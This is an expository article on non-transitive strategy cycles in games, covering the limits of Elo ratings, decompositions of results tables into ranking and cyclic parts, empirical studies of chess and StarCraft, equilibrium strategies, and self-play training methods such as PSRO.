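# Non-transitive strategy cycles and whether playing strength lies on a single scale

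## What would it mean for playing strength to lie on a single scale?

A cycle is a chain of players or strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Results that contain a cycle are called non-transitive, and no ranking can agree with all of them. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) lists the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II among those where cycles occur in practice, and chess, shogi and Go as games that people consider mostly transitive. The question also matters outside games. Armies choose weapons to use against other weapons, and anyone who argues that a far more capable AI would win contests in general assumes that capability can be ranked, with that AI at the top.

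Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example. Two players each show a hand sign at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and matching signs draw. The table gives the points each row's sign earns against each column's sign.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

No ranking of rock, paper and scissors predicts every result, because the sign at the top always loses to one of the two below it. Of the six possible orders, three get one result wrong and three get two wrong. Average scores can't rank the signs either, since every row of the payoff table adds up to zero.

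### Policies, players and orders

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain equals the other side's loss, so the table needs only one number per cell. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation of a game. "Always show rock" is a policy, and so is "show whatever would have beaten the opponent's last sign", which reacts to the opponent but follows a fixed rule. One policy beats another when it scores more than half the points on average over many games, with one point for a win, half for a draw and none for a loss. This is equivalent to an average above zero in the units of the table above.

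Beating someone therefore takes only an edge, and a cycle can consist of small edges. Bartholdi and Mikhailov's *The topology of poker* gives an example from Texas Hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and all share five on the table. The jack and ten of clubs beat a pair of red twos 54% of the time, the twos beat the king and two of clubs 63% of the time, and the king and two beat the jack and ten 55% of the time. These hands are dealt by chance, so the example doesn't show whether poker players also form cycles.

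Dice make the same point with less machinery. Poddiakov, in *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, describes a set of four by the statistician Bradley Efron, with these faces:

| Die | Faces | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |

Die A rolls higher than die B two times in three, and B does the same against C, C against D, and D against A. Comparing the dice's averages doesn't reliably show which one is more likely to win. C has the highest average of the four but usually loses to B, which always rolls a 3.

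Results are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. A total order ranks every pair and has no cycles. A partial order also has no cycles, but it leaves some pairs unranked. An example is the set of rock, scissors, and a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Rock beats scissors, and the random policy breaks even with both. The random policy cannot be ranked level with both, because rock and scissors would then have to be level with each other. The three therefore form a partial order in which rock ranks above scissors and the random policy is not ranked against either.

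A policy also differs from a player. A trained neural network with frozen weights is a single policy, whereas a person learns and tires, and in effect plays different policies from one year to the next. Pooling a changing player's results can produce a cycle that never existed on any single day. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026), a paper on how people choose between options, shows how with an example that goes back to Condorcet. Three equal groups of people rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The same arithmetic applies if the groups are three seasons of a league and the options are its three players. Each season then has a consistent ranking, but the combined results contain a cycle. Claims about cycles are easiest to check for policies,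 and claims about human players need to specify the period they cover.

### Three claims about a single scale

Someone who calls strength a single scale may mean any of three things, each more demanding than the one before.

(a) Weak transitivity: one can put the players in an order without cycles, so that each scores at least half against everyone below.

(b) Strong transitivity: in addition, a step up the order never lowers the score against any third player, and normally raises it.

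(c) A predictive rating: each player has one number, and a fixed formula applied to two players' numbers gives the score of their meeting.

The first two names come from the statistics of paired comparisons, which treats sports results and consumer choices as tables of probabilities. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) define all three formally in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* and describe how they nest. Any table of results that a rating predicts is strongly transitive, and any strongly transitive table is weakly transitive, but neither converse holds.

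Si's three win rates, shown in the next table, are weakly but not strongly transitive. Each cell gives the row player's score against the column player.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 60% |
| B | 10% | – | 90% |
| C | 40% | 10% | – |

A takes 90% of the points from B, B takes 90% from C, and A takes 60% from C. The order A, B, C therefore has no cycle, but B does better than A against C, so a captain who needs a win against C should send B, the second-best player. C also does better than B against A, taking 40% of the points to B's 10%. Pooling results from different seasons cannot explain this pattern, because Si proves that no mixture of groups yields these three numbers if each group on its own satisfies a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. Something particular to the pairing of A with C must affect the results.

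Strong transitivity can hold while a predictive rating fails:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 75% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% |
| C | 25% | 30% | – |

Here a higher-ranked player does better against every opponent than a lower-ranked one, but the win rates don't fit the usual rating formula, the one behind chess's Elo ratings. Under that formula, odds multiply along a chain. A's odds against B are 7 to 3, and B's against C are 7 to 3, so A's against C should be 49 to 9, or about 84%. The table has 75%, so no choice of three ratings can reproduce all three win rates.

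A defender of ratings can correctly answer that the formula was wrong, not the ratings. If neighbouring players are one unit apart, and a gap of one unit means 70% and a gap of two means 75%, everything fits. Claim (c) therefore depends heavily on the word "fixed". *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (Ryan, 2016) proves that, for any finite list of items, strong transitivity holds exactly when each item can be given a number, in the same order as the items' results, and some formula reproduces every probability from those numbers. The formula must never fall as an item's own number rises, and never rise as its rival's does. So if claim (b) is true and the formula can be chosen after seeing the results, claim (c) follows automatically. Ratings add information to a ranking only if the formula is chosen first, or at least has a restricted shape.

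Rating models usually assume that a player's expected score depends only on the gap between the two ratings. With four players, this can fail whatever curve is used to convert gaps into scores. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives a strongly transitive example. Player 1 scores 6/8 against player 2, and player 3 scores 5/8 against player 4. If only the gap mattered, the gap from 1 to 2 would have to be larger than the gap from 3 to 4. Adding the distance from 2 to 3 to both would make the gap from 1 to 3 larger than the gap from 2 to 4, so player 1 should do at least as well against 3 as player 2 does against 4. But player 1 scores 7/8 against 3, while player 2 scores 8/8 against 4.

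Shah and colleagues explain such a table with an example of cars that differ in fuel economy and comfort. Buyers always choose the more economical car if it goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some randomness. Cars 2 and 4 differ by 12 kilometres per litre, so buyers always choose the more economical one, while cars 1 and 3 differ by 8, so buyers choose by comfort. The order of the cars stays consistent, but a single number can't represent both qualities.

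The choice among these claims affects how well anyone can forecast a match. Shah and colleagues considered tables in which each pair has met once, and asked how accurately the true probabilities can be recovered. Under strong transitivity, the error shrinks as the number of players grows, almost as fast as it does under a rating formula. Under weak transitivity, the error in the worst case is nearly as bad as with no assumption at all. There is some reason to expect strong transitivity to hold more often than a rating formula, at least in experiments on human choice. Shah and colleagues cite a study by Ballinger and colleagues that rejected all the one-number formulas it tried but usually did not reject strong transitivity. These findings may not carry over to contests between players.

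### Losing to nobody and beating everybody

All three claims concern results between members of a given set. A policy can also be strong or weak against opponents outside the set, including ones designed to defeat it, and game theory has separate terms for this.

A mixed strategy is a policy that chooses randomly among several actions with fixed probabilities. Suppose a player shows rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Always playing paper beats rock, loses to scissors and draws with paper, for an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a game. Always playing rock averages 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors averages 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, the policy that scores highest against this opponent, however badly it does against others. A policy's exploitability is the average amount it loses to its best response, here 0.1 points a game.

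The even mixture, a third of each sign, has an exploitability of zero, because each sign wins against it a third of the time and loses a third of the time. It is the only such policy, because against any other mixture the average scores of constant rock, constant paper and constant scissors add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive. If both players use the even mixture, neither gains by changing alone, and a set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent, including one built to defeat it. If the game's two sides differ, as White and Black do in chess, this guarantee holds for someone who plays both sides equally often (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*). John von Neumann proved in 1928 that two-player zero-sum games in table form have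 a solution of this kind.

Exploitability puts every policy on a single scale, but that scale does not order policies by who beats whom. Constant paper has the worst possible exploitability, 1, because constant scissors always beats it. Yet constant paper beats the 40/30/30 policy, whose exploitability is 0.1. The even mixture has the best possible exploitability but does not beat any policy.

A tournament of rock-paper-scissors programs shows how far the two kinds of strength can diverge. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) had 43 programs from competitions held in the early 2000s all play one another in matches of 1,000 throws. Many of the programs look for patterns in the opponent's past throws. This is the only way to win, but it can also make a program predictable.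 For each program, the researchers recorded its average result against the field and, as a proxy for exploitability, its average loss to the opponent it did worst against.

| Program | How it plays | Average result | Loss to worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | predicts opponents by many methods | +288 | 4 |
| RussRocker4 | predicts opponents from a statistical model of past throws | +172 | 530 |
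| RandBot | each sign a third of the time | 0 | 1 |
| R226Bot | 20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors | −213 | 400 |
| RockBot | always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

RussRocker4 did well on average but lost heavily to one opponent. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses the same programs to test policies written by language models, also warns of this combination. RandBot is almost unbeatable but wins almost nothing, and it came 17th when Lanctot and colleagues scored each program by its average result minus its worst loss. Greenberg came first on that score by both winning and avoiding heavy losses, so safety and winning need not conflict. Yet only five of the other 42 programs did worse than Greenberg against every opponent. Under strong transitivity, the top program would do at least as well as all 42 against every opponent. Some of the shortfall is probably noise, because no program can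 truly gain an advantage over RandBot and the order of results against it is due to chance. AntiFlatBot, which was included to exploit a single opponent, FlatBot3, came last, ten places below it.

The losses in the last column are lower limits, because measuring exploitability exactly requires the best response, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes can be hard to compute in general. When Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning programs against each of the 43 separately and kept the best result, the average loss rose from 316 points a match to 420.

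Which of the three claims holds, and how nearly, depends on the set of competitors. Adding one competitor can break an order, as when paper is added to rock and scissors, which form a total order by themselves. The strength of a cycle also matters. A cycle in which each player beats the next 51% of the time meets the same definition as rock-paper-scissors, but it would hardly affect a forecast. Bertrand and colleagues place real zero-sum games on a spectrum from fully transitive, with no cycles, to fully cyclic, with every player in one cycle. Finding where StarCraft, Go, chess, poker and war fall on that spectrum requires measurement.

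## How much of a game's results can one rating per player explain?

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo proposed for chess in 1961 and which Go servers, video games and many sports have since taken up. Each player has one number, and the gap between two numbers gives the expected score:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. After each game the winner gains K × (1 − the winner's expected score) points and the loser gives up the same amount, where K is a constant, 16 or 32 in Elo's original scheme. With K at 32, a win between equals transfers 16 points, and a win by a player rated 400 points lower transfers 29.

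The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 on a different scale. In this model, every player has a fixed strength, and the difference between two players' strengths determines the probability of a win. Elo estimates those strengths by adjusting the ratings after each game.

Elo and Bradley-Terry both assume additivity. In both models the odds of a win (its probability divided by the probability of a loss) multiply along a chain of players, as the previous section showed, so the logarithms of the odds add. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of the odds by 400 converts it to rating points. A 75% score then corresponds to a difference of 191 points, and two such steps in a row add up to 382 points, which corresponds to a 90% score.

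### Where a single rating goes wrong

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that if all players meet equally often, Elo ratings settle at values for which each player's predicted total score equals its actual total score. Rock, paper and scissors each win one pairing and lose the other, so their total scores and ratings are equal. Elo then predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, although the actual win rate is always 100% or 0%.

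Ratings can also fail when there is no cycle. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player tables, including the one below. Player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Elo's predictions come from the ratings that reproduce the three players' totals.

| Pairing | True score | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | 51% | 33% |
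| Player 1 against player 3 | 51% | 69% |
| Player 2 against player 3 | 99% | 81% |

Player 1 scores 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 points out of 2, player 2 scores 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48, and player 3 scores 0.50. Since ratings follow totals, Elo puts player 2 first, 120 points ahead of player 1, and predicts that player 1 will lose to player 2, although player 1 wins that pairing.

Elo's ranking is useful for betting on round-robin tournaments among the three, because player 2 would win most of them. The rating misleads only readers who take it to show who beats whom. The table satisfies weak transitivity but not strong transitivity, because player 2 does better than player 1 against player 3. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) show in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Elo recovers the true order, given enough games, when strong transitivity holds and everyone meets equally often.

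The condition that everyone meets equally often matters because the schedule of pairings can change the ratings. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that any one schedule that connects all the players leads to a single set of final ratings. But if log-odds do not add up, some other schedule leads to different ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs meet equally often, the ratings are equal. If A and C never meet, A settles 191 points above B, and B settles 191 above C. Elo then predicts a 90% score for A against C, but A would score 25%. If instead A and B never meet, B has the highest rating.

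Even when a game is strongly transitive, a lopsided schedule can make the ratings badly wrong. Tang and colleagues construct a strongly transitive example with five players in which only four of the ten pairs ever meet. Player 3 plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of those games. Player 2 plays the strongest player and loses 99% of those games. However many games they play, the ratings imply that player 3 would score 98% against player 2, although player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time. Real schedules are less extreme but far from random. In seven of the eight sets of records that Tang and colleagues examined, higher-rated players tended to meet higher-rated opponents.

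Duplicate players also distort ratings. Suppose one player always shows rock, one always shows paper and one always shows scissors, and then a second scissors player joins. If everyone plays everyone else once, rock scores 2 points out of 3, each scissors player scores 1.5 and paper scores 1. Rock now has the highest rating, though it plays exactly as before. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this matters in AI research, where a pool of competitors often contains many near-copies of one program.

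### Splitting a table into a ranking part and a cyclic part

Balduzzi and colleagues also show how to separate the part of a game's results that ratings explain from the rest. The method has four steps, and Bertrand and colleagues' three players can serve as an example.

1. Convert each score to log-odds. In rating points, 51% becomes 7 and 99% becomes 798.
2. Average each player's log-odds over the whole table, counting zero for the player against itself. Player 1 averages (0 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5, player 2 averages (−7 + 0 + 798)/3 = 264, and player 3 averages (−7 − 798 + 0)/3 = −268.
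3. For each pairing, take the difference between the two averages. This is the ranking part.
4. Subtract the ranking part from the log-odds. The remainder is the cyclic part.

| Pairing | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | +7 | −259 | +266 |
| Player 2 against player 3 | +798 | +532 | +266 |
| Player 3 against player 1 | −7 | −273 | +266 |

In the cyclic part, each player is 266 points ahead of the next, and the last is 266 points ahead of the first. The split is a version of the Hodge decomposition, a theorem originally from geometry that uniquely separates a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates.

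Results can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. In this table, player 1 beats both of the others. The cyclic part measures how far the log-odds are from being additive. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if the log-odds around every triangle of players sum to zero. Here they sum to 7 + 798 − 7 = 798, and the cyclic part assigns a third of that to each pairing. One way to measure how much ratings can explain is to add up the squared log-odds. The ranking part accounts for two thirds of that total and the cyclic part for one third.

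Hamilton and colleagues propose an index that divides one plus the size of the cyclic part by one plus the size of the ranking part. They tested it on three simulated rock-paper-scissors players. When the players could show only rock and scissors, the index stayed at or below 1, meaning that the ranking part was at least as large as the cyclic part. When each player favoured a different sign, the index exceeded 1, and it grew without limit as each player came closer to always showing its favoured sign. A rough indication took far fewer games, but the estimate needed more than 1,000 games per pair to settle closely, and few human competitions supply that many.

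Storing the cyclic part in full takes a separate number for every pair, which means 4,950 numbers for 100 players. Balduzzi and colleagues' extension, multidimensional Elo, approximates it with a few numbers per player. In the simplest version each player has a rating r and a point (a, b) on a plane, and the predicted log-odds of player i against player j are

r_i − r_j + a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j.

The last two terms add up to a positive number when the shorter turn around the origin from i's point to j's point is anticlockwise. If rock is at twelve o'clock, scissors at eight and paper at four, each sign beats the next one anticlockwise.

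Balduzzi and colleagues tried this version on results among eight Go programs, seven of them variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and the other a rival named Zen. Three of the programs form a cycle. The cycle includes an AlphaGo variant with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another with a policy network, which proposes moves.

| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
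| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong winner in two of the three pairings, and the extension picks the right one in all three. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the extension uses 24 numbers to describe only 28 pairings among eight programs, so we should expect it to fit much more closely than Elo.

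### Strength and consistency

A disc game uses only the plane from multidimensional Elo. Each player is a point (u, v), and the log-odds of i beating j are u_i × v_j − v_i × u_j. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a single cycle runs through all the players if the origin lies inside the smallest polygon enclosing their points, and that the results are transitive if it lies outside. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes that players whose points lie along a straight line always form a transitive group. It also notes that in Kuhn poker, a miniature version of poker, the two axes correspond to betting habits such as honesty and scepticism.

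When a disc game is transitive, one can turn the axes until every v is positive. The log-odds of i against j then become

v_i × v_j × (s_i − s_j), where s = u/v.

Bertrand and colleagues call s a player's strength and v the player's consistency. The stronger player is always favored, and the two players' consistencies make that advantage larger or smaller. Consistent players reliably beat weaker opponents and lose to stronger ones, while inconsistent players have close to even odds in every game. If everyone's consistency is 1, the formula is the same as Elo's.

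This formula fits the three players above exactly if, for example, their strengths are 2, 1 and 0 and their consistencies are 0.013, 3.03 and 1.52. Player 1 is then the strongest but has almost no consistency. Bertrand and colleagues show that their method ranks players 1 and 2 correctly and Elo does not. But this is a weak test, because one disc game can reproduce any three-player table in which no score is 0% or 100%, even a cyclic one.

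With more players, one disc game is rarely enough. By a standard result in algebra, any table of log-odds is a sum of disc games, at most half as many as there are players. Multidimensional Elo first removes a ranking based on averages, then splits the remainder into disc games. Bertrand and colleagues' disc decomposition splits the whole table at once, without assuming that its largest component is a ranking.

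At most one component of the decomposition can be transitive. If two were, we could rotate the axes of each so that all its v values were positive. Multiplying each player's two v values and adding the products across players would then give a positive number. But the components are at right angles, so this sum must be zero.

Bertrand and colleagues blended a pure Elo game with a purely cyclic disc game in different proportions to measure how quickly Elo's predictions worsen. They hid a fifth of the pairings, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the hidden scores. The next table gives the typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of the mean squared error they report.

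| Weight of the Elo game in the blend | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, 1 number per player | 0 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 28 |
| One disc game, 2 numbers | 0 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 0.2 |
| Two disc games, 4 numbers | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 |

When a quarter of a game is cyclic, Elo's forecasts are off by 10 points. In an even blend of transitive and cyclic play, a single disc game barely improves on Elo, probably because a disc game has to be either transitive or cyclic and the blend is both.

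The theorem's one transitive component does not always give the game's true ranking. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) construct a transitive table whose transitive component puts players in the wrong order, and another transitive table that splits into two cyclic components with no transitive component, though they describe such cases as rare. The ranking part of multidimensional Elo has the same weakness. Both methods can misrank players because they try to match the size of every score, while who beats whom depends only on whether each score is above or below 50%.

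They compress the scores before fitting Elo, using a function that shrinks large margins much more than small ones, until all wins count nearly the same. In a transitive table without ties, the best player beats everyone, the next beats everyone except the best, and so on. With wins counted this way, the players' total scores, and so their Elo ratings, follow the true order. Bertrand and colleagues' three players, for example, would have 2, 1 and 0 wins. One number per player can therefore always preserve the order of a tie-free transitive table, even where no Elo rating can reproduce the scores.

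### Chess and StarCraft among human players

Bertrand and colleagues fitted a single disc game to two large datasets of human play. The chess dataset has more than 4.7 million games from the site Lichess, played by more than 40,000 people between August 2019 and May 2020. In each game, one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. The StarCraft dataset, from the site Aligulac, has more than 1.7 million tournament games among 20,000 players. The researchers pooled each player's games across StarCraft's factions.

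Most pairs in such records have met rarely or never, and a score from a handful of games is mostly noise. Bertrand and colleagues therefore repeated the fit using only pairs that had met often. In chess, the fitted game was already strongly transitive at cutoffs of 60 and 70 games, and it became fully transitive when they kept only pairs with more than 80. In StarCraft, the fit remained less transitive than in chess even when every pair had played more than 200 games.

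They conclude that both games are transitive among people, chess more so than StarCraft. Their use of "transitive" is looser than the definition in the previous section, since it requires only that the largest disc game be transitive. Smaller cyclic components and individual cycles may remain. The filter also leaves an unusual sample in which few groups of three players will all have met one another more than 80 times, so few cycles could be detected. Pooling StarCraft's factions may hide further cycles.

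Adding a second number per player improved forecasts of human games only modestly. In matches between computer programs, the disc decomposition improved most on Elo in games that researchers consider cyclic, such as Kuhn poker and Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops among several battlefields. On the human StarCraft data, the model fitted noise until Bertrand and colleagues added a penalty that pulled every player's consistency towards 1. With the penalty, it could forecast better than Elo, but the improvement was smaller than on the programs' games.

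Tang and colleagues studied a wider range of records, and their results both undermine Elo and explain its success. They tested the Bradley-Terry model on chess, Go, StarCraft, tennis, Scrabble, the board game renju, the card game Hearthstone and people's votes between language models. For most of these, they fitted separate ratings to each half of the games, then checked whether adding the first half's ratings improved the forecasts for the second half. If Bradley-Terry were correct, the first half's ratings would add nothing. They did improve the forecasts, except for Hearthstone and the language models, where another check, based on a disc game, found a violation. The researchers therefore rejected the model for all eight records.

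Game results can fail a test of the Bradley-Terry model even if there are no cycles. They would also violate the model if players improved or declined, or if the curve relating ratings to scores had a different shape from the one it assumes, and a test on millions of games can detect tiny violations. Tang and colleagues note that testing for transitivity directly is hard when most pairs of players have never met.

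They then compared forecasts of the next game. In the table, lower numbers are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.693. The vector rating gives each player eight numbers and can represent cycles. The pair record uses only the two players' past meetings to predict the result.

| Record | Games per player | Elo | Vector rating | Pair record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
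| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Elo beat the vector rating in StarCraft and Scrabble. In Go and chess, the vector rating matched or beat Elo but lost to TrueSkill, another system built around a single skill number. The vector rating won in Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of deck with thousands of games each.

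Tang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of data. A model with more numbers per player can describe more kinds of game, but its forecasts are worse until it has enough games to learn those numbers. The vector rating forecast better than Elo among the 480 Go players with the most games, and also on simulated games between versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, once many games were available. Elo's good record among human players is therefore partly a result of limited data, and is weak evidence that the games themselves are additive.

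A compromise is to keep one rating and add a small correction for the type of opponent. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) sorts the errors in the rating's forecasts into a few categories and learns a table of which categories have an advantage over which others. The table needs far fewer numbers than a record of every pair. The paper applies this method to Hearthstone and Age of Empires II, where some strategies are known to counter others.

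## Why do strategies beat one another in circles, and does adapting end the circle?

Equilibrium strategies, which lose to nobody on average, limit where cycles can occur. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of policies has one. Let A be the payoff table, and let p and q be the two players' mixed strategies, so that p·A·q is the first player's average payoff. Then

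max over p of (min over q of p·A·q) = min over q of (max over p of p·A·q).

On the left, the first player announces a mixture and the opponent picks the best reply. On the right, the opponent announces first. The two sides are equal, so announcing first is no disadvantage. In a symmetric game, both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than the other and the value must be zero.

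In a symmetric game, at least one mixture of policies loses to no policy. To see why, suppose every mixture lost to some policy. Then, by a standard result on linear inequalities, one mixture q would beat every policy in the game. Since q is made up of those policies, it would also beat itself, which is impossible because any strategy in a symmetric game averages exactly zero against itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) treats this equilibrium mixture as a substitute for the best player in games that have no best player.

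In chess, checkers and Go, both players see the whole board and move in turn, so the safe strategy need not randomise. The proof, usually credited to Ernst Zermelo, starts from the final positions, each labelled as a win, a draw or a loss. Each position one move earlier is then labelled with the best result the player to move can reach from it. Repeating this step eventually labels the starting position. A policy that always chooses a move with the best label never does worse than the starting label, whatever the opponent does, and if it plays both colours equally often it scores at least half the points. Researchers have solved checkers, but chess and Go are far too large to solve.

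Every policy in a cycle loses to another policy in that cycle, so a policy that loses to no opponent cannot belong to a cycle.

### Where cycles come from

Errors alone can produce a cycle, even in a game with no luck and no hidden information. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, use a game small enough to check by hand. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player wins by always leaving a multiple of three, so the first player should take two stones and leave six. The second player must then leave five or four, and loses either way if the first player keeps playing correctly.

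Suppose four policies all open correctly and play perfectly, except that each mishandles one position when it moves first. Each pair plays two games, and each policy moves first in one of them.

| Policy | Moving second, it leaves | Moving first, it errs when facing | It beats 2–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 stones | 5 stones | B |
| B | 4 stones | 4 stones | C |
| C | 5 stones | 4 stones | D |
| D | 5 stones | 5 stones | A |

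When B moves first against A, A leaves four stones, which B mishandles. When A moves first, B also leaves four, but A replies correctly. Each policy's error matters only against opponents who steer the game towards it, so four equally flawed policies form a cycle.

Hidden or simultaneous choices produce cycles of another kind. In rock-paper-scissors no sign is a mistake in itself, but an opponent can exploit any player whose next sign is predictable. Bluffing in poker is similar. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out that a competitive player has to bluff, that bluffing all the time is a bad strategy, and that the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. More careful play doesn't remove these cycles, and players can protect themselves only by randomising.

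Cycles can also arise when players commit to a set-up before play begins. *Intransitively winning chess players' positions* (Poddiakov, 2022) gives four arrangements of chess pieces, A and C for White and B and D for Black. When two opposing arrangements share a board and White moves first, A has the advantage over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. This doesn't contradict Zermelo's argument, because every complete board still has a definite value, but no number can measure the strength of one side's arrangement on its own.

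Alexander Filatov has shown that the number of such arrangements in chess is astronomically large, though nobody has measured what share of all arrangements they make up. They cannot arise in an ordinary game, and Poddiakov writes that they hardly matter for practical play. Arrangements matter more in games where players choose a deck or an army in advance. If both sides choose in secret, the choice is a kind of rock-paper-scissors. If one side sees the other's choice first, it can pick the counter.

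### The hardest player to beat and the player who wins most

A fifth stone-game policy, which makes no errors and leaves four stones when it moves second, never loses a match. It beats B and C 2–0 but only ties A and D 1–1, because it never gives them the position they mishandle. The flawed policy D beats A 2–0, so it does better against A than the perfect policy does.

Balduzzi and colleagues describe a similar gap between two groups of players. In one group, three players slightly favour rock, paper and scissors respectively. In the other, each player almost always plays its favoured sign. Each group can mix its players into a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, so the two groups tie when they meet. But the second group can win far more points from an opponent who always plays rock.

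Poker programs have to choose between playing safe and exploiting their opponents' mistakes. Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with about 10^161 decision points. It is designed to play an approximate equilibrium and mostly does not try to exploit its opponents, because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone usually becomes exploitable too.

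In one of Brown and Sandholm's tests against Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, Libratus's precomputed strategy lost 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a fixed compulsory bet). After they removed its rare actions in the last two betting rounds, it won 18 thousandths. The margins of error were 15 and 21, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself, but they report that such pruning tends to help against programs that do not adjust. Pruning also makes a program more predictable and therefore easier to exploit, and the full version of Libratus did not use it in those rounds.

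In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading professionals by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 20 days and 120,000 hands. Its precomputed strategy covered only some bet sizes and, early in a hand, rounded others to the nearest one it covered, so an opponent could look for sizes where rounding made it play worse. Each night, Libratus selected bet sizes that the professionals had used heavily and that were far from the ones it covered, computed equilibrium replies to them, and added the finished replies the next morning. Most of these replies did not depend on the professionals' habits, so they also protected Libratus against other opponents. No unchanged copy of Libratus played the same match, so the effect of these additions on the margin is unknown.

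### How self-play circles, and how to stop it

In self-play, a program trains until it beats its current version, and the new version becomes the next opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues note that this works if beating the latest version implies beating all earlier ones, which is true only when results are transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its StarCraft II program, compares this to an agent "chasing its tail".

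The usual remedies keep the old versions as opponents. Fictitious play trains each new policy against an even mixture of all earlier ones. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, generalise the idea:

1. Start with a small pool of policies.
2. Play the members against one another and record the average results in a table.
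3. Use the table to compute a weight for each member.
4. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against the weighted mixture, add it to the pool, and return to step 2.

Weighting every policy in the pool equally gives fictitious play, while putting all the weight on the newest policy brings back the circling. The weights can also come from an equilibrium computed from the results of the pool's policies against one another. In the next table, all three methods start with rock. The table shows the mixture each method trains against and the policy it then adds.

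| Round | Newest policy only | Equal weights | Equilibrium weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock → paper | rock → paper | rock → paper |
| 2 | paper → scissors | 1/2 rock, 1/2 paper → paper | paper → scissors |
| 3 | scissors → rock | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper → scissors | 1/3 of each → nothing beats it |
| 4 | rock → paper | 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper, 1/4 scissors → scissors | finished |

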